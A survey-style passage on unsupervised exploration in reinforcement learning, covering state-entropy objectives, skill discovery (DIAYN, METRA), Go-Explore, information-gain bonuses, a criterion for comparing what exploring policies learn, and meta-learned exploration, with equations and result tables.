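Two years before the two-phase guarantee, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, had proposed a single measure of how well a policy covers its environment. Let $d(s)$ be the share of its time that the agent spends in state $s$. The entropy of the visited states is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s) \log d(s)$$

and it is highest when the agent spends equal time everywhere. An agent that spends 97% of its time in one of four rooms and 1% in each of the others scores 0.17, and one that divides its time equally scores 1.39. This is different from policy entropy, because an agent that steps at random has the highest possible policy entropy but may hardly leave the first room.

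In each round, the algorithm estimates the current $d(s)$ and gives each state a reward equal to the slope of the entropy with respect to $d(s)$, which is $-\log d(s) - 1$. In the example, the most-visited room gets −0.97 and each rarely visited room gets 3.61. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps the reward finite for unvisited states. The agent then learns a policy for these rewards and adds it to its collection.

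At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it until the episode ends. Mixing policies at every step can keep the agent from reaching places that each policy would reach on its own. For example, if one policy goes to the left wing of a building and another to the right, choosing once per episode covers both wings across episodes, while choosing again at every step may leave the agent moving back and forth in the hall.

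Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection of policies approaches the highest achievable entropy. But Jin and colleagues calculate that to turn this into a guarantee about later tasks, the entropy would have to be so close to its maximum that the number of episodes would grow with $S^5$, where $S$ is the number of states. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) addresses how to reach near-maximal entropy in as few episodes as possible. It treats the problem as a game in which one player predicts where the other will go, and the other tries to surprise it.

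### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

A record of experience still leaves the agent with all the planning to do when a task arrives. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, have the agent prepare a repertoire of behaviours instead. Their method, DIAYN, gives one policy a label $z$ as an extra input, and the policy's behaviour under a particular label is a skill. At the start of each episode the agent draws a label at random and follows that skill to the end. Meanwhile a classifier looks at each state and guesses which skill is running. The reward is

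$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

where $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and $p(z)$ is the chance of drawing it.

With 8 equally likely skills, $p(z)$ is 0.125. If the classifier assigns the right skill a probability of 0.5, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.125 = 1.39. The reward is 2.08 if the classifier is certain of the right skill and 0 if it does no better than chance. The skills therefore learn to visit different states, which makes them easier to tell apart, and as the classifier improves, the reward becomes a clearer training signal.

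DIAYN also rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly near the states other skills visit will end up in some of those states, where the classifier will confuse it with them. It therefore has to visit states far from theirs to be both random and recognisable.

The agent learned skills without any task reward, and some of them resemble tasks that a designer might have set. A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips. Some skills solved classic control problems, namely balancing a pole and driving a car out of a valley. Starting from the best skill also sped up later learning on three simulated robots, although Eysenbach and colleagues did not count the steps of task-free training in the comparison. In a harder test, a second policy learned to choose a new skill every 100 steps so that a four-legged "ant" could visit five waypoints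 in order. This did better than several standard methods, including one with an exploration bonus.

The weakness lies in what the classifier needs. Once it can tell all the skills apart, the reward is at its maximum, even if the skills differ only slightly. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised this, and relied on the random actions to push the skills apart. METRA, a method from 2024, rewards distance directly. It learns a map $\phi$ of the states on which one step of the agent covers a distance of at most 1. Each skill is a direction $z$ on the map, and the reward for a step is the distance it covers in that direction:

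$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^{\top} z$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the distance between start and finish, measured along $z$. An agent that runs in a circle earns nothing, and one that makes steady progress for 100 steps can earn up to 100.

### An archive of places to return to

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) attributes most failures of exploration to two faults. The first, detachment, is when an agent loses track of a promising area, for instance because the novelty that led there has worn off. The second, derailment, is when the agent knows the way back but fails to get there because it keeps trying random actions on the way. An agent that takes a random action 1% of the time completes a 300-step journey without one in only about 5% of attempts.

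Their method, Go-Explore, deals with both by keeping an archive. It groups similar states into cells and stores one way of reaching each cell. The agent then repeats a short loop:

1. It picks a cell from the archive.
2. It returns there without exploring, usually by loading a saved state of the simulator.
3. It takes random actions from there, 100 of them in the Atari games.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found a better one.

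The resulting action sequences work only if the game behaves exactly as before. In a later stage, the agent uses them in place of human demonstrations to learn a robust policy, while the game randomly repeats some of the agent's actions.

Go-Explore still depends partly on the task. It can use the score to choose between two routes to the same cell, and its final policy learns from the task reward. But the archive drives the agent outwards, and it would grow even without a score.

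In the general version, a cell is an Atari screen that the program has turned to greyscale and shrunk until many similar screens look the same. The program chooses how much to shrink the screens and adjusts this as the game goes on. The same method found routes with better-than-human scores in all 55 games tested. Shortly before, Agent57, a successor to "Never Give Up" that also uses novelty bonuses, had beaten the human average across the Atari games, though in easier tests where the games were mostly predictable. For two games, Ecoffet and colleagues also made a version with cells they defined by hand, using the agent's room and position and, for Montezuma's Revenge, its level and keys.

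| Game | Best earlier score | Go-Explore, shrunken screens | Go-Explore, hand-chosen features | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 6,954 | 102,571 | 6,463 |

The earlier scores come only from tests in which the game randomly repeats actions, so they leave out the 8,400 points that "Never Give Up" scored on Pitfall!. The 1.7 million score on Montezuma's Revenge is above the human world record of 1.2 million.

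A more practical test used a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only when it succeeded. A standard algorithm found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, although it counted the same hand-defined cells as Go-Explore and had 50 times as many frames. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on them succeeded 99% of the time. Since both methods used the same cells to measure novelty, the comparison is good evidence that returning reliably matters in its own right.

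Few real environments allow an agent to reload a saved state, so Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to travel back to a chosen cell. With the hand-chosen features, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall!, far below the results with reloading but well above those of earlier methods.

### Two tests from 2021 and what followed

By 2021 there were many methods for exploring without a task but no agreed way to compare them. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with twelve tasks, four for each of three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent first practises with one of the bodies for up to 2 million steps without a task reward. It then gets 100,000 steps to learn a task such as running or jumping. A score of 100% means the agent does as well as one trained on the task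 for 2 million steps.

None of the eight methods came close on most tasks, and the best scored between 40% and 70%. When agents received exact positions and speeds as input, starting from a random network was about as good as most kinds of task-free practice. Practice helped more when agents had to learn from images, which suggests that much of its value came from learning to interpret them. Methods that learn skills, including DIAYN, did worse than those based on prediction or on spreading out visits, though Laskin and colleagues suspect that their way of adapting the agents didn't suit skills. The most awkward result for the view is that in 9 of 18 comparisons, more practice brought no improvement or made the agent worse at learning the task.

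The benchmark reuses only the trained networks and discards the recorded experience, so it doesn't test the kind of reuse that Jin and colleagues described. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) keeps more of what the agent has learned by combining task-free exploration with a world model, a network that learns to simulate the environment. It finds that this combination prepares agents effectively for control from images.

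Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, asked whether the exploring itself can carry over to new environments. They object that the usual novelty bonus depends entirely on the agent's own history. An agent that has seen a hundred keys loses interest in keys, although a key in a new building is still worth picking up. Their reward therefore also depends on how rarely the environment changes in a particular way:

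$$r = \frac{1}{N(s') + N(c)}$$

Here $N(s')$ is the number of visits to the new state and $N(c)$ is the number of times the agent has seen the same change. Picking up a key for the first time earns 1/2, while stepping onto a new square earns only 1/451 if the agent has seen that kind of change 450 times.

These rewards would shrink to zero over time, so the method resets all the counts at random moments. Episodic bonuses instead reset counts at the start of each episode, and Parisi and colleagues explain why they avoid this. Suppose the agent can enter either a pair of rooms, which it can walk between, or a single dead end. If the counts reset every episode, the pair always gives more reward, so an agent with no other reward will never enter the dead end.

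When the agent is given a task, it keeps the exploration policy fixed and adds that policy's action preferences to those of a new policy that learns from the task reward. At first, the agent mostly explores as it did before, but the task reward gradually comes to determine its behaviour.

Parisi and colleagues' agent practised in three environments from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes, and then moved to ten, seven of them new. Before any training on the tasks, it interacted with more objects and reached more goals than agents with any of four other bonuses. The agent that counted visits did well mainly in familiar environments. Those with random network distillation or forward-model error behaved almost at random, and on all but the easiest tasks they learned more slowly after practising than from scratch. In a similar test in Habitat, the simulator of real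 interiors, Parisi and colleagues' agent practised in one apartment and then visited more than twice as many places in seven unseen scenes as any of the others. Several of the others often did worse than random movement.

So a habit of exploring can carry over to new versions of an environment, but whether it does depends heavily on the reward used to train it. The grid worlds also differed only modestly, since they all shared the same actions and basic rules. No agent learned the task in the largest one after the transfer.

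*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) goes further in the same direction by having the agent set its own goals. One policy searches for goals that are hard for the main policy, which then trains on those of medium difficulty. Difficulty is the share of failures after the first few attempts, so a goal that the agent misses at first but reaches in three of its last five episodes has a difficulty of 0.4. This favours goals that the agent can reach after some exploring over goals that it can reach at once. Pappalardo used grid worlds with a million combinations of goals, rules and objects, and kept 100,000 of them for testing. The trained policy explored and adapted better than DIAYN or training from scratch, including on new goals, rules and maps.

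In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that a skill learned by METRA no longer produced the same path when they moved the agent from the fixed starting point used in training. The policy had tied its movements to absolute position. They conclude that wide coverage in training is necessary but not sufficient for skills to generalise. To fix this, they hide from the policy the information already in the map $\phi$, which is largely about location, so that "walk forward" depends on the state of the body and not on where it is.

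### Who decides what is interesting?

Even when an agent explores without a task, its designers influence what it explores by choosing which features of its state to use. In Hazan and colleagues' test with a simulated ant, 29 numbers describe each state, which allows far too many possible states to count. They reduced these numbers to seven by keeping the ant's two coordinates and combining the other 27 at random into five. The ant then covered more ground, which this choice of features had encouraged. For DIAYN's waypoint task, Eysenbach and colleagues got better results when they gave the classifier only the ant's centre of mass. Parisi and colleagues measured changes in a panoramic view so that turning on the spot would not count as a change.

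The Go-Explore results give a rough idea of how much such choices matter. Switching from shrunken screen images to hand-chosen features multiplied the score on Montezuma's Revenge by 40, although the version with hand-chosen features also used some of this domain knowledge to choose which cells to return to. The original *Go-Explore* (2019) describes cells as "interestingly different" states, and a designer who knows that keys open doors has a good idea of which differences are interesting. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) criticises this reliance on domain knowledge. Its method sends the agent to the edge of the region it knows, choosing places that are neither too familiar nor completely new. However, it measures familiarity by counting visits, so it still needs states that recur.

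The choice of features limits which tasks exploration prepares an agent for. An ant that has covered every position on the floor is well prepared to walk to a given spot, but may have little experience that helps it wave one leg. Pappalardo acknowledges that the rule for turning states into goals "encodes an inductive bias" about which behaviours are worth mastering. Theorists have also proved that coverage and skill objectives can miss information.

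The objection is right, but the view still holds, because choosing features once is less work than writing a reward for every task, and Pappalardo's default features, the counts of each kind of object on the grid, hardly describe the tasks that followed. The objection does rule out the claim that these agents are ready for anything.

A designer can also use a language model to choose an agent's goals, since its training text describes what people do in kitchens, workshops and games. ELLM, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompts a language model with a written description of the agent's situation to get sensible goals. If the agent is next to a tree, the model might suggest chopping wood. The agent earns a reward when a description of what it has just done is close enough to one of the suggestions. An agent that picks tasks by how fast it is improving can get stuck on trivial variations,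 such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. To prevent this, OMNI, introduced by Zhang and colleagues the same year, uses a language model to select the interesting tasks from those within reach, given what the agent can already do.

In Motif, also published in 2023, Klissarov and colleagues showed a language model pairs of messages from NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, and asked which it preferred. They trained a reward function on the answers, then trained an agent on that reward. The agent scored higher in the game than one trained directly to maximise the score, even though its own training never used the score.

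NetHack is a favourable case for using a language model's preferences, because the game describes events in text and its players have written about it for decades. Those preferences are probably a worse guide in an environment that few people have described, which is also where a designer most needs help. A designer who uses a language model chooses a model, prompt and description instead of features, and the agent inherits the model's oversights.

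Skill discovery has also moved toward outside guidance. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) uses large pretrained models, and *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) uses people. Safety is one reason to want such guidance. Laskin and colleagues warn that a robot practising without a task reward may harm itself or its surroundings, and they suggest limiting exploration to what people would accept. Breaking a vase is a rare change, so a robot that seeks only new states or rare changes has no reason to avoid it.

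## The case for rewarding information

An agent that has visited every room of a house may still not know which switch controls which light. If its next task is to turn off the attic light, knowing what the switches do helps more than having seen every room. Researchers who want to reward information conclude that when the later task is unknown, an agent should receive a bonus for learning how the environment works, not for variety that teaches it nothing. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) want the agent to learn, in as few steps as possible, an accurate model of what its actions do, so that a designer can reuse it for later tasks.

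Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter studied an ideal agent whose only goal is to gather as much information about its world as possible in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it does not treat noise as information. In the case they focus on, the agent considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, so nobody can build it exactly, but practical methods approximate the same idea.

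### Information and noise

The agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each a complete account of how the environment responds to actions, and gives each world $w$ a probability $p(w)$. An observation changes these to new probabilities $p'(w)$ by Bayes' rule. The amount of information in the observation is the size of the change:

$$\sum_w p'(w) \log_2 \frac{p'(w)}{p(w)}$$

The information gain of an action is the average of this quantity over the observations that might follow, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. It can also be calculated from predictions:

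$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{prediction of each world})$$

Here $H$ is entropy, and both averages weight each world by its probability. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see next. The second is noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which world it was in, so experience can remove only the difference between the two terms.

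Suppose an agent has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and thinks both equally likely. The table gives the value of one more toss, in bits.

| What the agent has seen | Total uncertainty | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Ten heads in a row | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| At least one tail | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A single tail proves that the coin is fair. After that, the agent can learn nothing more by tossing it, even though each toss is as unpredictable as a coin toss can be. An agent rewarded for surprise would keep tossing, just as it would keep watching the noisy television, while an agent rewarded for information would stop.

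This works only if the possible worlds differ in their rules. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a problem with rewarding information about the current state instead. Each throw of a fair die creates new uncertainty about which face is up, and looking at the die removes it, gaining the agent $\ln 6$ nats of information, or about 2.6 bits. The agent could throw the die forever and collect this reward every time without learning anything new about dice.

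### Estimating the gain from disagreement

Exact Bayesian updating requires too much computation for a large neural network. Houthooft and colleagues' 2016 method, VIME, uses an approximate Bayesian network and calculates the bonus after each observation. Shyam and colleagues call such bonuses reactive, because the agent must find something informative by chance before it has a reason to return for more information.

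Their own method, MAX, trains several forward models on different samples of the agent's experience and treats each as a possible description of the environment. The models tend to agree where the agent has plenty of data and differ where it has little. The agent's bonus depends on how much they disagree. Suppose two models predict whether a door leads left or right. If one gives left a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50–50, the outcome is just as uncertain but the disagreement is zero. The agent therefore gets no bonus for noise once all the models have learned that it is noise.

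The agent can calculate this disagreement before it acts. MAX uses the models to simulate different courses of action, and picks one that should take the agent to places where the models disagree.

Shyam and colleagues tested MAX on a chain of 50 states, about half of which swapped the effects of "left" and "right" so that the agent could not succeed by repeating one action. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two methods that did not plan their exploration had covered 40% of the transitions after 60. When the researchers turned the first state into a trap with random outcomes, MAX slowed down but still explored the chain.

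A second experiment tested whether models learned during exploration helped with later tasks. A simulated cheetah explored without a task, and the team then used its models to train policies for running and flipping. The models from MAX's exploration led to better policies than those from reactive exploration. This supports reusing models for new tasks, but both tasks used the same body in the same environment, so the experiment did not test reuse in new versions of the environment.

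### A bonus that fades

A bonus for information should disappear once the agent has learned its environment, leaving only the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under mild conditions, the bonus approaches zero as the agent observes more transitions, and the value of each policy approaches its value under the task reward alone. The main condition is that the agent's initial beliefs do not rule out the true dynamics.

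It may take a very long time, however. For one standard type of model, the proven rate is

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly outcomes depend on them. With $\alpha = 2$ and two inputs, shrinking this rate tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. With 20 inputs it takes a trillion times as much. Real environments may be easier, but for a robot with dozens of joints and sensors, the proof gives little assurance that the bonus will fade within a practical amount of training.

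The same paper compares bonuses in a version of MountainCar where the noise is worse at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Information gain, estimated from disagreement between the models, fell towards zero as they improved, while prediction error and total uncertainty levelled off well above zero. An agent that planned ahead using information gain solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for an otherwise identical agent using total uncertainty. When the noise was the same everywhere, the figures were 17 and 10.

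The good results depended on combining planning with the information bonus. In the version with constant noise, an agent that received the bonus only after the event never solved the task in that time. In mazes, planning without the bonus helped little. A designer who adds an information bonus to an agent that cannot plan should therefore expect less improvement.

Disagreement has a weakness of its own when an agent plans a route. If every step of the route passes through the same poorly understood corridor, the agent counts the same gap in its knowledge many times. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, correct for this by subtracting whatever the earlier steps of the planned route would already reveal:

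$$r_t = \log(\text{disagreement}_t + \text{noise} - \text{overlap with earlier steps}_t)$$

The noise term, a constant estimated from the models' errors, keeps very small disagreements from mattering. The experiments compared CIG with six other bonuses on twelve tasks, five of which included a source of noise that the agent's actions affected. In the three noisy grid worlds, only CIG and a simpler disagreement bonus still succeeded regularly. Success rates dropped almost to zero for random network distillation, forward-model error, a state-entropy bonus, E3B and a combination of E3B with disagreement.

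Without noise, the agents sometimes ranked differently. In one maze with obstacles, the state-entropy agent succeeded about twice as often as the CIG agent. Rewarding variety can therefore work better when the variety doesn't come from noise and the task requires it. The test also favoured disagreement bonuses, because all the agents trained on imagined routes of only about 15 steps, which gives an episodic bonus like E3B little data to use.

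In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) compared six exploration rewards in many small simulated environments. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering all the states and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting states evenly. They argue that even visits matter because the world can change, and an agent whose exploration bonus has faded may never find a door that somebody has since unlocked. A mix of information gain and novelty came close to the best result on all three measures and also did very well at collecting task rewards. These results are good evidence for rewarding information, but they also support keeping some reward for novelty.

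### Comparing what two agents could know

Coverage, model accuracy and success on a few tasks are indirect measures of what an agent has learned. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues proposed a more direct test, checking whether the history one policy collects could substitute for the history another would have collected.

If one agent opens two closed boxes and another opens only the left one, the first can write down everything the second saw, but the second would have to guess what is in the right-hand box. The first agent has therefore explored strictly more.

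In general, let $E_w$ be the probabilities of the first policy's possible histories in world $w$, and $T_w$ those of the second's. A decoder $G$ is any procedure, possibly using random numbers, that turns a history of the first kind into one of the second. It has to work without being told which world is real. The error of the best decoder in its worst world is

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G \, \sup_w \, d(G E_w, T_w)$$

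where $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. (The symbols inf and sup mean the minimum and maximum, or the limits if no exact minimum or maximum exists.) The first policy explores at least as well as the second if, for every finite stretch of the second's history, this error approaches zero as the first policy runs for longer. If the reverse is false, the first policy strictly dominates the second.

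This definition bears directly on unforeseen tasks. If someone later has to choose among a few options with payoffs between 0 and 1, using only a decoded history, the best expected payoff is at most $\delta$ lower than with the real history, whatever the decision is about. The comparison also starts at the beginning, so it includes opportunities that the agent has permanently lost, whereas the guarantee by Orseau and colleagues covers only what could still happen from the agent's present position.

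### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues apply the test to a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it has to choose between two modes, and the choice is permanent:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off the machine's display.
- Play leaves the display on and tells the agent nothing about the alarm. The agent's buttons choose the digit on the display, and a fair coin chooses its colour.

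Inspection strictly dominates play. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows exactly how the display works, so an agent that inspected can reproduce the history of one that played by generating display outputs from the known rule and copying what it heard from the alarm. An agent that played cannot reproduce the inspection result, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. Any decoder therefore has an error of at least 1/2 in one of those worlds.

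Several familiar rewards nevertheless lead the agent to play. One is a pseudo-count bonus, which favours play because the display keeps showing different symbols, whereas almost every observation after inspection is the same blank reading. If the bonus is one over the square root of the count, an agent that inspects can earn at most 202 over 10,000 steps, while an agent that plays can earn at least 278. Playing is the better choice for any run of 64 steps or more.

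Rewarding surprise has the same result, even though the agent predicts as well as possible. At startup, either mode produces one of four equally likely symbols, so the agent earns 2 bits of surprise whichever it chooses. One of those bits answers the question about the alarm if the agent inspects but is meaningless if it plays, yet the reward is the same. After that, the playing agent gets another bit of surprise each time the coloured display updates, while the inspecting agent gets none from the blank display. Every optimal policy therefore plays, for any discount factor between 0 and 1. A similar reward based on squared probabilities has the same optimal policies.

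Empowerment rewards the agent for being in states where its actions have a lot of influence on what it will observe. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005:

$$\text{empowerment} = \max_{p(a)} \, I(a; o)$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $o$ is the observation after the last of them, and $I$ is the number of bits that each gives about the other, with the maximum taken over all ways of choosing the actions. One-step empowerment is 2 bits at a junction where four actions reliably lead to four different rooms, and 0 in a locked cell where every action has the same result. An agent that maximises empowerment keeps its options open, which is often sensible, but a lever adds just as much to its empowerment after it has learned what the lever does.

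The display is such a lever. The agent can choose between two kinds of digit, so its empowerment is 1 bit whenever the display updates. Its empowerment is 0 when the alarm is due to report. Play earns half a bit per step on average and inspection earns nothing, so every policy that maximises average or discounted empowerment chooses play.

An agent that maximises information gain inspects, for any discount factor below 1 and any fixed number of steps.

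### The same failure with state entropy and skills

Viteri and colleagues found similar failures in two common methods of exploring without a task, using even smaller environments. In the first environment, the agent can take a test, which moves it to one of two rooms depending on a hidden bit, or move at random, which takes it to either room with equal probability. It then stays in that room. For a given value of the bit, the test always leads to the same room, so the states visited vary less across runs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the entropy of the visited states is 0.33 if the agent always takes the test and 0.95 if it always moves at random. An agent that maximises state entropy therefore never takes the test and never learns the bit.

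The second environment has a reading action, which reveals the hidden bit, and two other actions that each lead to a separate, uninformative room. A DIAYN agent with two skills can earn the full reward by sending one skill to each of these rooms, where the classifier can easily tell them apart. At most one skill can use the reading action, since otherwise both might end in the same state. The agent therefore reads the bit at most half the time, and may never read it.

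These two examples are stronger than the alarm in one respect. The alarm result depends on requiring the decoder to work in every one of infinitely many worlds. Viteri and colleagues' prior gives "never" a probability of 1/2, the first possible moment 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. After ten silent moments, the chance that the alarm will still ring is only about 0.1%, so an agent that played is almost certain of the answer and has only learned it late. On average over worlds, its disadvantage vanishes. In the environments with a hidden bit, an agent that doesn't read the bit never learns it. Making the alarm silent would have the same effect, and the display would be just as attractive to agents that maximise counts, surprise or empowerment.

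### Learning less for a larger reward

Some formulas for rewarding changes in belief also fail. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, each described by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals the first three one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The first action is more informative. The table gives each action's total undiscounted reward under four measures of how much the agent's beliefs change.

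| Reward for each change in belief | Four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change in probabilities | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in probabilities | 1.875 | 3 |
| Squared change in square roots of probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |

If the reward is the total absolute change in probability, learning everything at once earns 1.875. The true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16, and the other 15 worlds each drop from 1/16 to 0, which adds another 15/16. When the agent learns only the first bit, eight worlds drop from 1/16 to 0 and eight rise from 1/16 to 1/8. Each group contributes 1/2, so the reward is 1. The second and third bits also earn 1 each, bringing the total to 3.

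By this measure, the reward for a single update is at most 2, because probabilities add up to 1. Spreading the learning over several updates avoids this limit. An agent that maximises absolute change therefore chooses to learn three bits and lose the fourth forever. An agent that uses square roots makes the same choice. Both do so for any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1.

Information and squared change do not have this problem, because their expected totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. For squared change, the three stages earn 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4, or 0.44 in total. A further stage revealing the fourth bit would add 1/2 and bring the total to 0.94, the same as for learning everything at once. On the alarm, all four rewards lead the agent to inspect under any discount factor below 1, so a designer who tested them only there would see no difference between them.

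### How far the guarantee reaches

Viteri and colleagues prove a general theorem for a finite number of possible worlds. If the agent initially gives every world some probability, then a policy that strictly dominates another has a higher undiscounted total of both information and squared change. An agent that maximises either total therefore never chooses a policy that another available policy strictly dominates. If some policy can reproduce everything that any other would have seen, the policies that maximise either total are exactly those that can do this.

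The proof uses the fact that one of finitely many worlds must be the least likely. If that world has probability 1/16 and a decoder's average error is 0.001, the decoder's error in any one world is at most 0.016. With infinitely many worlds there may be no lowest probability, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in an unlikely world is large. This happens in the alarm example, where, over unlimited time with no discounting, an agent that plays collects 2 bits of information just by listening, and one that inspects also collects 2. The theorem extends to some infinite sets of worlds under further conditions.

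For any set of worlds, finite or infinite, some score always respects the criterion. One such score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the policy's errors in reproducing a long list of other experiments. But no algorithm can compute such a score for every policy. For example, a policy might wait until some computer program stops, and only then read a hidden bit. Its score must be high if the program eventually stops and low if it never does, so an algorithm that computed the score would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

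A difficulty for the whole view is that information gain counts every bit equally. A fixed 1,000-digit number painted on a wall contains about 3,300 bits, while learning which of two keys opens the exit provides only one. An agent with limited time may gain more information by reading the wall but do worse at almost any task. A designer can use the score's weights to make some experiments count for more, but has to guess what will be useful later, and an information bonus was supposed to make that guess unnecessary. Supporters can reply that the alternatives do no better, since a novelty bonus also rewards reading the wall.

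Learning everything may also be impossible. If the first action reveals one of two hidden bits and destroys the other, no policy can learn both, and the criterion does not rank the choice of which bit to reveal.

All these proofs concern policies that are exactly optimal for their rewards. An agent trained by trial and error may never reach such a policy, and may read the hidden bit many times during training before it learns to stop. Practical estimates of information gain also introduce errors, because five neural networks poorly represent a complete set of possible worlds.

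Viteri and colleagues also tried choosing policies directly by how well they reproduce other experiments, using 22 small sets of worlds and only three steps of interaction. On the hardest four-step experiment, minimising the average error over the possible three-step experiments did better than squared change in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier test on ten sets, with a different measure of success, produced no wins over squared change, five ties and five losses.

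## The case for learning to explore from many tasks

A designer who rewards novelty, coverage or information decides in advance how much exploration is worth. Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning leave that decision to training. They use task reward alone to train an agent to learn a new task within a few tries, so the agent should learn to explore only as much as its training tasks make worthwhile.

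### When exploring pays without a bonus

In each new task, an agent finds two boxes. Box A always gives a reward of 0.5. Box B has a 0.4 chance of being full, in which case it gives a reward of 1 on every try, and otherwise it always gives 0. The agent has to open box B to find out whether it is full.

If the agent has only one try, box A is better because it gives 0.5, while box B gives 0.4 on average. With three tries, an agent that always opens A collects 1.5. An agent that starts with B, and switches to A if B is empty, collects 3 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6, or 1.8 on average. The extra 0.3 is all task reward, and the agent gets it by using what it learned on the first try to choose a box on the other two.

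With two tries, whether to open A or B first depends on the weight $w$ that training gives to the second try. Always opening A is worth $0.5 + 0.5w$ and starting with B is worth $0.4 + 0.7w$, so starting with B is better only if $w$ is above 0.5. An agent trained to maximise the reward of each try separately would never open B.

### An agent that learns in its memory

The agent can benefit from the first try only if it remembers the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what an agent learns in the weights of its policy, which usually take many episodes to change. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) instead uses a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers carried from each step to the next. At every step the network receives the current observation, the last action, the reward for that action and a signal for whether the episode has ended. It keeps its memory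 between episodes of the same task and clears it before each new task. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

The weights change slowly over many tasks. After training, they can stay fixed while the agent adapts to a new task through its memory alone. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues published the same idea at about the same time in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016).

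Duan and colleagues first tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among several slot-machine "arms" with unknown chances of paying out. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, RL² collected an average total reward of 83.5. The Gittins index, a method theorists derived for this kind of problem, collected 82.8, and random choice 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins agent's choices, it matched that agent's score. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

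They also trained an agent to find a target in small 3D mazes, with two episodes in each maze. In mazes it had never seen, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it had learned to search and then to use what it found. In larger mazes, which it had not trained on, the averages were 180 and 152. The second route was as short as the first or shorter in 92% of small mazes but only 71% of large ones, and the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

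### Three conditions, removed one at a time

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) names three conditions under which an agent that only maximises task reward should learn to explore. The environment has to repeat, so that early discoveries stay useful. The agent needs a memory that spans episodes. Training has to credit an action with rewards that arrive in later episodes, which the weight $w$ represents in the two-box example.

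Their agent is a small pretrained language model. It uses its recent history of observations, actions and rewards to estimate the value of each possible action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It played three-armed bandits and Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, where reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. After each episode the environment changed with probability $1/n$, so each version lasted $n$ episodes on average. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the environment.

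| Condition | Setting | Bandits | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | $n = 30$, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Little repetition | $n = 3$ | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| No repetition | $n = 1$ | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| Short memory | 128 tokens | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Very short memory | 32 tokens (bandits), 64 (Frozen Lake) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
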